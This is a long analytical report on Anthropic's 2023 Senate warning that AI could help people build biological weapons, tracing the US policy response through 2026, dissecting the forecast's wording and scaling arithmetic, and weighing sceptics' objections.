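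In October, Anthropic still described its process as one it was establishing. That month it also asked policymakers to give legal protection to companies that test their models for national security risks, and suggested that this could include a disclosure protocol for sharing their findings. There seems to be no public account of which companies joined the pilot, what Anthropic told them, or whether any of them changed a model as a result.

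There was no formal arrangement until March 2025, 20 months after the hearing, when all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including biological ones. The Forum had spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement looks like the successor to Anthropic's pilot, although the announcement doesn't mention the pilot. By July 2026, Anthropic's public summary of its voluntary commitments listed the Forum under information sharing and did not mention the pilot either.

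It is hard to tell from outside how much good the agreement has done. A review in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how it was implemented and used unclear. The Forum's progress update *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) gave a few more details. Members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures, and used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. This is fairly close to what Amodei had described in 2023.

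In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* named the companies sharing information as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn for nine safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. The Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but gave no examples. It also planned to include other leading developers, which would matter because participation is voluntary and none of the six companies is Chinese. In 2023 Amodei worried that some developers would not act responsibly, and those developers are the least likely to join.

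## What was the Senate told, and what did Washington do with it?

Amodei gave his warning to senators who wanted to regulate AI. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing on 25 July 2023. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, hoped to use it to "write real laws, enforceable laws", and had already concluded that the country needed some kind of AI regulator. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, also wanted legislation but wondered whether the leaders of either party would act.

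Amodei was the only witness to bring new findings on biology. The other two, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, whose research underlies much of modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, concentrated on the danger of losing control of machines more capable than people, but both also mentioned biology. Russell wanted the law to force companies to withdraw any system that helped terrorists build biological weapons, and Bengio wanted weapons experts and AI researchers to develop defences together.

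### Three classes of risk

Amodei sorted the dangers of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, had already arrived or soon would. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and might, at the extreme, threaten all of humanity.

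He spent most of his time on the medium term, which he said had an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He also gave a tactical reason in his written testimony. Long-term risks were too abstract to legislate about directly, he argued, so it might be best to approach them by first addressing nearer ones, such as those from biology, as practice.

The red teaming took up only a few sentences of his statement. He called the models' current help incomplete and unreliable, and said that the officials Anthropic had briefed all "found the results disquieting", but he gave the senators no scores or examples.

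### What the senators asked

The senators asked mostly about other subjects, including election disinformation, telephone scams, the livelihoods of Nashville musicians and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened material for OpenAI. None asked how often Claude's answers had been right, or whether a search engine would have done as well.

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal recalled Amodei telling him how Anthropic tested its model. He contrasted Anthropic's world-class specialists with the graduate students another company had apparently used, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but declined to criticise other companies. He thought fixed requirements mattered less than a process that could change as people learned which tests worked, and compared the situation to inspecting aircraft a few years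 after the invention of flight. He said the key in biology had been to use world experts and focus on a few things, but that other subjects might need a different approach.

Blumenthal also described the work as a search for risks that Claude 2 might raise, so the specialists may have tested some version of that model. Amodei neither confirmed nor corrected the description.

Amodei wanted tests to catch dangerous models before release. He expected them to fail at least once because the science was so young, so he also supported a power to recall or modify models that turned out to be unsafe. When Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, all three witnesses nodded.

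Recalling a model is of little use once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Blumenthal raised this problem by asking about LLaMA, a model from Meta whose first version had leaked. The witnesses mostly used "open source" to mean open-weight models. Bengio warned that as these models improved, people could misuse them without much expertise or computing power. He wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and make sure someone evaluated them before release.

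Amodei was more measured. He thought the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks and that openness was good for most sciences, but he worried about the trend. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, and it loses these options when it releases the weights. He suggested challenging the advocates of open release to find safeguards that were harder to remove. Russell thought developers should perhaps be liable for misuse, and imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place. Meta had no representative at the hearing to respond.

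Hawley was more interested in who controlled the technology. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, which Amodei guessed was a percentage in the "low double digits". Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10%, and Amodei agreed this was broadly correct. Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei replied that this wasn't happening then and that he couldn't speak about the future.

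Hawley was worried that a few large companies would use AI to capture people's attention and profit from it. He didn't suggest that Google's money had influenced the warning about biology. Anthropic's commercial interests are a reason to want independent evidence for that warning. Alarming claims can advertise how powerful a product is, as sceptics said at the time, but the compulsory tests that Amodei wanted could also have delayed Anthropic's own releases.

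### The three recommendations

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the chips themselves and the finished models on companies' servers. He wanted the United States to keep its lead and to keep the technology away from people who would misuse it. In his written testimony, he called for strict cybersecurity standards that companies like Anthropic would have to meet.

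Hawley took this as a question about dependence on foreign factories, and asked about Chinese components and a possible invasion of Taiwan. Amodei said he had been thinking more about where American technology might end up, but he agreed that Taiwan was a concern. He said the frightening uses of AI were two to three years away, whereas moving chip production to the United States looked likely to take five to seven years.

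The second recommendation was to test and audit new models at regular points during training and before release, giving priority to national security risks such as the misuse of biology. Amodei wanted Congress to go further than the White House commitments by requiring tests for all models and keeping those that failed off the market. He acknowledged that this might slow AI development substantially, and that a slowdown might be necessary.

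Third, he asked Congress to fund the science of measurement. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, oversee the testing. He also supported a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would help a wider range of researchers study the risks. He told Blumenthal that without good measurements, regulation would be a "rubber stamp". Anthropic's own study supports this recommendation, since six months of work with leading specialists had not measured uplift.

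Amodei presented the three recommendations as parts of one plan. He said a secure supply chain would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict standards on its own companies, and better measurement would make those standards meaningful. When Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities, Amodei chose testing. He didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran it, but he wanted it soon. For biology, his target was "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

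### How the warning changed as people repeated it

In his written testimony, Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Before the hearing ended, the warning was already being repeated without keeping to that date or condition.

Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, shortened the timeline in his opening remarks. He told the witnesses that a number of them had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. Later he said superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away too, and used viruses and pandemics as examples. This combined two forecasts, which the witnesses then separated. Amodei answered that truly autonomous systems would take longer than the biological risks, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said the wait could be a few years or a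 couple of decades.

Amodei also made his own warning stronger when he spoke. His oral statement repeated the key sentence from the written version but left out the condition about safeguards, although he went on to describe Anthropic's own protections. Journalists who left out the condition were therefore often quoting him accurately. Fox News, for example, printed the spoken sentence. Later, in answer to a question, Amodei said that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". That is a stronger claim than calling the risk substantial, because a substantial risk can be well below 50%.

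The newspapers made different choices about what to keep:

- **The Washington Post.** The full version of The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023), as the Indianapolis Business Journal carried it, first gave the date as "in as little as two years" and many paragraphs later as two or three years. It left out the written condition, but quoted Amodei's remark that "we're going to have a bad time" if nothing restrained AI systems, which is a looser version of the same idea.
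- **The Washington Times.** The Washington Times (2023) printed both Blumenthal's two years and Amodei's two to three. It kept his admission that the models were incomplete and unreliable, but not the condition.
- **Reuters.** Bartz, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, gave no date beyond "medium-term". Bartz quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps" and stopped before the words "incompletely and unreliably", but did report that AI couldn't yet help to build a weapon.

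Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) broadened the subject to "weapons of mass destruction".

Dropping a year from the date was a fairly small error. Omitting the condition mattered more because it made a warning about unprotected models read as a prediction about AI in general.

The senators' own offices gave biology less prominence than the headlines did. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office began its account with election security. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced his questions as being about large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moved overseas.

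### The test tubes at the White House

The box of test tubes was the best-known attempt to alarm Washington in 2023, and published accounts differ on who was responsible for it. According to Bloomberg Law, Casagrande carried it in, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. The box was slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube and held a dozen tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly.

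According to the New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got the instructions from ChatGPT and packed the box, which a colleague then took to the meeting. The instructions were accurate and named the raw materials to buy.

The simplest explanation is that Casagrande was the colleague, though this is a guess because The New York Times doesn't name the colleague. Esvelt would then have prepared the box and Casagrande carried it, and the only real conflict between the accounts would be over who got the recipe from the chatbot.

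In either version, the demonstration was vivid but limited. It showed that Esvelt, an expert who had warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years, could get useful instructions from a chatbot and obtain the parts. It didn't show that a novice could do the same, and nobody assembled anything. The box was at least as good an argument for controlling the sale of the ingredients as for controlling chatbots, and controlling those sales became a large part of the policy debate.

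### From private briefings to an executive order

It is hard to show that Anthropic's warning changed what the government did, because others, including Matheny and whoever took the test tubes to the White House, gave similar warnings that year. Anthropic certainly had access to officials and senators, but there seems to be no public record of who accepted Amodei's offer of a private briefing, or of any decision that changed as a result.

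In September 2023 the same subcommittee held another hearing on AI legislation, where the witnesses included Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Tech Policy Press reported that Smith was also due to attend the first of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings organised by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Casagrande and Kaplan wrote their December statements for this series, so Gryphon's account of the red teaming reached the Senate in writing. Gryphon staff also attended a meeting in November on what US law might require of AI developers to prevent biological harm, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023). This shows that people in Washington heard the findings, but not that they acted on them.

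President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing. It directed the government to create guardrails against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Semafor mentioned the order, the speech and Amodei's testimony together, but that does not show that one caused the others.

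The hearing can't have given Biden the idea of acting on AI, because he had said on 21 July, four days earlier, that he would soon take executive action on it. Anthropic's earlier briefings might still have influenced the order's section on biology. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who now advises Anthropic, later recalled that the order had "a long section on bio" and that the administration had been very alert to the danger, according to AlterNet. His account confirms that officials took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show who had persuaded them.

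One of the executive order's more practical measures dealt with screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Laboratories can buy custom genetic material from commercial suppliers, and screening means checking both the customer and the sequence before the sale. The rule applied only to laboratories with federal funding, according to a clarification from the Center for Humane Technology. A president can fairly easily attach conditions to federal money, but only Congress could require screening across the whole industry.

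The executive branch continued to work on the problem in 2024. In June the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI might improve attackers' ability to plan and carry out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). In October a national security memorandum set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models, including for biosecurity, and asked for a plan for classified tests. The plan had to include safeguards to keep the tests from being mistaken for work on offensive weapons, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The memorandum came much closer to Amodei's second recommendation than anything Congress had done, but companies could still decline testing.

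### Repeal and neglect

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, leaving the 2024 DNA screening policy in doubt. Trump told officials to produce a revised version by August 2025, but it still hadn't appeared a year after that deadline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). A White House official called the old policy inadequate and technically limited, and said the administration was strengthening it.

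By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 White House staff focused on biological security. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this team shrank rapidly under Trump, and that at times nobody at the White House worked exclusively on biosecurity. The replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The White House did not answer questions about staffing, but said its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing".

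The New York Times reported that federal budget requests for biodefence, the amounts the president asks Congress for, fell by nearly 50% in 2025. But the Council on Strategic Risks found that actual spending peaked in 2024 and declined only slightly in Trump's first year.

Amodei's recommendations had therefore made little progress two years after the hearing, when the period covered by his forecast began. Companies were still briefing officials, and in July 2025 OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters to discuss using its systems for biological defence. But the government had fewer specialists of its own who could judge what the companies told it.

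### Hacking brings testing back

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, mainly because new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could break into computer networks. Officials began to favour the kind of oversight they had rejected before. In May the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the White House was considering letting companies release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Amodei had made a similar comparison to cars and aeroplanes in 2023.

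The order Trump signed in June was milder. It asked companies to submit their most advanced models for inspection voluntarily, Semafor reported, and it was aimed at cybersecurity, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Almost three years earlier, Amodei had asked for compulsory tests, with biology near the top of the list. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the agency Amodei had suggested, but Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the centre had the money or authority to do its job.

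A system for testing models for one danger can be extended to others, as Amodei had told the senators. Some signs of this had appeared by August 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer described recent briefings on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. It also cited a Politico report of a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

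### The letter on synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026, the heads of several rival AI companies published a joint letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders and the customers who place them. The signatories included Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Ground News' *AI CEOs Urge Congress to Require DNA Screening for Bioweapons Risks* (2026), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Semafor. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz, 2026) also lists Microsoft among the companies. The signatories warned that AI was eroding the knowledge barriers that had kept people from making dangerous pathogens, much as Amodei had forecast in 2023. A bipartisan Senate bill already took the same approach to screening.

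The proposed remedy had changed, however. Amodei's three recommendations in 2023 all dealt with AI itself, through chips, the security of models, and tests, and none mentioned synthetic DNA. Screening happens later, when someone tries to buy the materials, so it can help even if the buyer got advice from a stolen model or an open-weight one with its safeguards removed. Responsible companies can't prevent such misuse by protecting only their own models, so screening is a sensible addition. It is also convenient for the signatories, because most of the burden would fall on companies that sell DNA.

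*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes current screening as uneven across the industry. It also predicts that systems that compare orders with a list of known threats will, over time, fail to catch agents designed with AI. Microsoft researchers had already found that AI-designed toxin variants could evade existing screening software, and they developed a fix. A legal requirement to screen would address suppliers that don't screen at all, but the government would still have to keep the screening up to date.

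## What exactly was forecast, and how was it derived?

Anthropic stated the forecast three times in two days, in slightly different words. Some versions are much easier to satisfy than others, so anyone judging whether the forecast came true has to decide which version to check.

### Three versions of the forecast

When Amodei spoke to the senators, he left out the condition about safeguards in his written testimony. He also described the risk differently. He had written that the change could give more people the technical capability for a large-scale attack, but according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he spoke of more people carrying out attacks. A listener could easily have taken this as a prediction that they would.

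Anthropic restored the condition in its blog post the next day but changed the claim. It worried that the risks from unprotected models "may be actualized" in two to three years rather than five or more. This claim sets a lower bar than "all the missing pieces", because a model could speed up an attacker, and even make new things possible, while still leaving several gaps in the attacker's knowledge. "Actualized" is also vague, since it could mean either that models acquire the ability or that somebody uses it.

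| Version | How likely | Condition | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, written testimony | "substantial risk" | "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | AI fills in all the missing pieces, which "could greatly widen the range of actors" able to attack |
| Senate Judiciary Committee, spoken testimony | "substantial risk" | None in that sentence | AI supplies all the missing knowledge, "enabling many more actors to carry out" such attacks |
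| Anthropic, blog post | "may be actualized" | "If unmitigated" | AI speeds up attackers and lets them do things they otherwise couldn't |

In all three versions, Amodei described a risk that models would gain a certain ability. He didn't predict whether anyone would use it in an attack, and he gave no probability. He came closer to giving one in August, in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, when he said that the danger wasn't certain to arrive in that time and that it "could be 50-50".

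A forecast at those odds is hard to refute. Suppose that Amodei meant 50% and a sceptic would have said 5%. If models gain the ability on time, the result favours Amodei's view over the sceptic's by ten to one. If they don't, it favours the sceptic's by less than two to one (95% against 50%), so a miss would do little to discredit the reasoning.

### Four claims in one sentence

The forecast combines four claims, which people can check separately:

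1. Models will supply the missing knowledge. Researchers can test this by putting expert questions to a model, much as Gryphon did. "All" is a demanding word here, because a model that explains every difficult step but one hasn't met the standard.
2. A lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. This is a claim about attackers, and no improvement in AI can make it true. Amodei told the senators that the need for expertise was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which leaves room for other barriers. Sceptics concentrated on this claim, especially where tacit knowledge was concerned.
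3. Many more people will therefore become able to attack. Checking this requires evidence about people, since someone can have a correct answer and still fail. Amodei didn't say how many people had the ability in 2023 or how many more would count as "many".
4. All of this holds only if safeguards are missing. To check it, researchers have to compare protected models with unprotected ones.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false, and the later evidence supports some much better than others. For example, Amodei would have been right about AI but wrong about the danger if a model knew everything a good virologist knows and attackers still failed because they lacked equipment or skill.

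The condition about safeguards also makes it hard to test the forecast by waiting to see what happens. If nobody misuses the protected models, the safeguards may have worked, or there may have been little danger to begin with. Testing a model with its safeguards off can help distinguish these explanations.

The warning that models will be dangerous without safeguards doesn't imply that safeguards will make them safe, since safeguards can fail. Anthropic also couldn't satisfy the condition alone. Attackers could turn to stolen or open-weight models, so safeguards would have to be in place on every sufficiently capable model.

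### A public bet on the forecast

Someone turned the testimony into a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. The question, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, resolves to yes if, by the end of 2026, an AI has enough knowledge to fill in all the missing pieces for someone planning and carrying out a large-scale attack. A high-level plan that lacks important details doesn't count. A company's internal experiments on a private model can be enough.

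These criteria cover only the claim about knowledge, not whether a novice could use the plan or whether knowledge was the main barrier. The question omits the condition about safeguards because it quotes the spoken testimony, but this matters less than it might, since a company can test a private model with the safeguards off. The "within three years" in the description would have ended in July 2026, while the title allows until December.

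The bet is hard to settle. One commenter doubted that a laboratory would announce such a result clearly. The question's author replied that a statement about a model's "extensive capacity" to help would be too vague, but that rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge of how to commit bioterrorism would probably be enough. The author thought this was roughly what Anthropic meant by ASL-3.

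That comparison became awkward in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule the danger out, without having demonstrated it. A trader who relied on the author's comment could have expected the question to resolve yes, while one who read the criteria strictly could have kept waiting for proof. An undated copy of the question shows a price of 64%, part of which must reflect guesses about how the author would judge ambiguous evidence.

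### The growth in computing

Amodei told the Senate that his forecast was "a straightforward extrapolation". He suggested roughly measuring an AI system's power by multiplying the quantity of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said the quantity of chips was growing by two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

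Doubling every two years is the same as growing by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41 times, each year. Multiplying the lowest rates together, and then the highest, gives

$$2 \times 1.41 \times 2 \approx 5.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 20$$

times a year. These rates compound:

| | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rates | 32 times | About 180 times |
| Highest rates | 400 times | 8,000 times |

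The largest figure is 250 times the smallest, but by any of them, far more resources would have gone into the models of 2025 or 2026 than into Claude 2. That is a good reason to make policy for future models as well as current ones. Amodei told the senators to "skate to where the puck is going".

He expected much of the growth to come from higher spending. He told Patel that spending on the largest models might rise by a factor of 100, but gave no date. That increase would take just under three years if spending grew fivefold each year, and nearly seven if it doubled each year. He thought developers might conceivably run out of data or computing power, but he didn't expect either.

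All of these figures describe what goes into a model, but nobody has a formula for how much knowledge of virology a model gains from 32 or 8,000 times as much computing.

### Why computing doesn't fix a date for biology

A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. Amodei told Patel that the loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, which is rare outside physics, but that specific abilities were "actually very hard to predict".

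Amodei had made this point a year before the hearing, as a co-author of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how well different sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, could add three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Results from the small versions alone would have shown accuracy staying near zero, with no way to tell when it would rise. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

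*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed data on how scores on particular tasks change as loss falls. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The growth rates that Amodei gave the Senate therefore can't predict when a model will gain a particular skill in biology, which could arrive early, late or not at all.

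Amodei's own confidence seems to have come from watching models learn other skills. He told Patel that a model's chance of getting a sum right may climb from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 long before anyone sees it add correctly. Patel suggested that models might improve at the missing steps in biology in the same way, from one right answer in 100 attempts to one in ten. "Exactly", said Amodei, who had seen many such transitions. On this view, the occasional expert-level answers of 2023 were the start of a steep rise in accuracy.

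This is a reasonable argument from experience, but people remember skills that took off more easily than skills that stalled. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that as models grow, their scores level off on some tasks and get worse on others. It also describes a program that predicts a model's later scores on a task from its past scores and detailed information about its losses. Across 66 tasks, the program had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula based on loss. A forecaster interested in biology would therefore benefit from measuring the same biological skill in a series of models.

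### Gryphon's test of earlier versions

Gryphon had done a small version of this by testing models that simulated those of several months or a year earlier. That test is the most direct public evidence for the forecast because it dealt with the same subject. Amodei relied on the same sort of comparison when he told Patel that the trend from previous models to current ones "shows every sign" of a real problem in two or three years.

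Casagrande described "more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times", which could mean 10,000 times each or 10,000 times in total. If each question was asked 10,000 times, the results were precise to within about one percentage point. A question answered correctly once in 1,000 attempts would then have produced about ten correct answers, so the test could have detected a skill at the hidden stage that Amodei described.

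If there were 10,000 attempts in total and 13 questions, each question got about 770. The margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, and there would be a 46% chance of missing a right answer that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Splitting the attempts among several versions of the model would make the results even less precise.

Either number is enough to show a sizeable improvement, but a forecast depends more on how many versions Gryphon compared, and Casagrande didn't say. Suppose a model's accuracy on some question rose from 5% to 20% in a year. If it keeps gaining 15 points a year, it will reach 65% after three more years. If the odds of a right answer keep multiplying by the same factor, it will reach about 96%. Or it might stay near 20%, because the model has already learned whatever its training text contains. Asking the question many more times wouldn't show which of these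 will happen.

Skills of this kind can improve quickly. Anthropic later reported that within a year Claude went from below to comfortably above the level of world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test. That makes the steeper curve look more plausible in hindsight, at least for written questions, but nobody could have inferred it from Gryphon's results in 2023.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

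An attacker's need for many correct answers in a row helps to explain how Anthropic could regard the models of 2023 as a small danger and still expect a serious one soon. Suppose that an attacker needs correct advice on six steps, and that a model is right on each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it is right on all six is $p^6$:

| Reliability on each step | Chance of all six being right |
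|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

Raising the accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% nearly triples the chance of getting all six steps right. The choice of curve in the previous example has an even larger effect. A model that is right 65% of the time on each step gets all six right about 8% of the time, compared with about 80% for a model that is right 96% of the time on each step.

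The example's assumptions are probably false, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. If the model's mistakes all come from one misunderstanding, it will tend to get every step right or several wrong. At the extreme, a model that is 80% reliable on each step would get the whole chain right 80% of the time. The attacker also does better if he can recognise a wrong answer and ask once more. This raises reliability on each step from 80% to 96%, and his chance of six right answers from 26% to 78%. A novice may be unable to recognise wrong answers, and so would not benefit.

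Uneven reliability can do the opposite. A model that is 99% reliable on five steps and 20% reliable on the sixth averages about 86%, but it gets all six right only 19% of the time. This is perhaps the most realistic complication, since Anthropic had found that its models often did well in some areas but rarely did in most. The average score could rise for years while continued failures on one step kept the attacker from succeeding. The number six is arbitrary too. With 20 steps, a model that is 95% reliable on each gets them all right only 36% of the time.

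The timing depends on how fast the error rate falls. If a model starts out 80% reliable on each step and its error rate halves every year, its chance of getting all six steps right rises from 26% to 74% after two years and 86% after three, which is close to Amodei's schedule. If the error rate falls by a tenth each year instead, the chance after three years is 39%. Anthropic and Gryphon may have known which rate of improvement was more realistic, but neither published the error rates.

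### An earlier date and a looser claim

Casagrande expected dangerous models sooner than Amodei did. In December 2023 he thought that models might still make too many errors to help plan a scientific project with many steps, but that "unless prevented, next year's models will not have this shortcoming". He also thought that models able to "truly aid misuse" might exist within a year of Gryphon's study, well before the forecast window opened. The two men didn't necessarily disagree about the technology, because a model could aid misuse without supplying all the missing knowledge.

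By October 2024, this seemed too early to Anthropic. *The case for targeted regulation* describes the uplift from a leading model as "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. The company thought the dangers it had warned of were now substantially closer. Its evidence included the best model score on a public test of advanced science questions, which had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year, compared with 81.2% for human experts. It said it didn't know exactly when the real dangers would arrive.

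In that post, Anthropic recalled warning in 2023 that models "might pose real risks" within two to three years, in hacking as well as in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is much looser than what Amodei told the Senate, because it covers more subjects and because a model could pose a real risk without filling in all the missing pieces.

Amodei was fairly satisfied with his record when he spoke to Patel again in 2026. He said the technology had improved at about the rate he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is good accuracy for a forecast about AI in general, but the window for the biological forecast was only a year wide, so an error of a year or two could easily put the danger outside it.

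## Why were skeptics unconvinced, and what has been answered?

Skeptics raised five main objections to Anthropic's warning. The study included no comparison with a search engine, and outsiders couldn't check its results. Both objections are about the evidence from 2023, and the forecast could be correct even if that evidence was weak. Skeptics who pointed to tacit knowledge disputed the forecast itself, specifically its claim that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Critics also argued that AI companies profit from such warnings, which is a reason to discount Anthropic's word on both the evidence and the forecast. An academic review in 2025 questioned the theory and the tests behind the whole subject.

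### No comparison with a search engine

Semafor's reporter, covering the red teaming in November 2023, thought there wasn't yet enough evidence that language models would raise the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. The reporter compared the concern to an earlier scare in 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing. Congress eventually banned sharing them in narrow circumstances, apparently to little effect. Homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people by 1995, whereas an AI-assisted biological weapon was still hypothetical in 2023.

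The anonymous blogger 1a3orn made the same objection in much more detail in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). The post's target was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, which argues that some models will be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn followed up every citation in the paper that concerned biological risk, including Anthropic's blog post and Amodei's testimony. For each source, 1a3orn checked whether it shows that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether it shows that a lack of this information is what prevents people from making biological weapons.

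In the experiment that policy papers cited most often, students without scientific training used chatbots to look into causing a pandemic, but no other students tried the same thing with Google. 1a3orn called Anthropic's statements the best evidence in the set, and said only Anthropic's data could conceivably have shown open models to be safe. But readers couldn't tell whether the specialists had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge on the internet, or whether textbooks and journal subscriptions would have closed the gap. 1a3orn concluded that Anthropic had supplied "more than zero evidence", but not enough to base policy on.

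This is a correct criticism of the 2023 study, and both Anthropic and Casagrande had acknowledged the gap. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast about later models, as several readers pointed out in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. One compared the problem to programming, where a person could spend hours learning online how to build a web application, but asking ChatGPT is much easier. 1a3orn replied that the post was about the poor quality of the existing arguments, and that a case against banning future open models would look different.

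Some biosecurity researchers argue that convenience alone is dangerous. The researchers who ran another experiment that 1a3orn criticised said they were claiming that models help people judge quickly what is feasible, not that models provide unobtainable information. 1a3orn answered with a parody in which Google's search engine doesn't appear until 2020 and alarmed biologists make the same argument against it. The parody is a good reply to anyone who thinks convenience is enough to justify a ban, but it doesn't show that convenience is harmless. A model acting as a patient tutor might keep someone going who would have given up after a week of confusing search results.

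In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei answered the skeptics by repeating that Google had never provided all the necessary information, and added that by the end of 2023 models were clearly going beyond it for some steps. He cited no measurements from that time. RAND's exercise had found no significant advantage for teams with a model, although a model could help with one or two steps without noticeably improving a whole plan. In Anthropic's later planning trials, people using its 2025 models did much better than those with only the internet. Those trials answer the objection for the 2025 models, but they can't show how the 2023 Claude compared with Google.

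### Tacit knowledge and living material

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University is a leading proponent of the tacit knowledge objection. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. She told Semafor that each step towards a weapon requires different, highly trained experts, and that AI can't replicate the wisdom gained from working in a laboratory.

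*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main cases. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The factory's staff had extensive protocols and samples, but they couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. It took five years to achieve production, including about three to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. The final product differed from the original.

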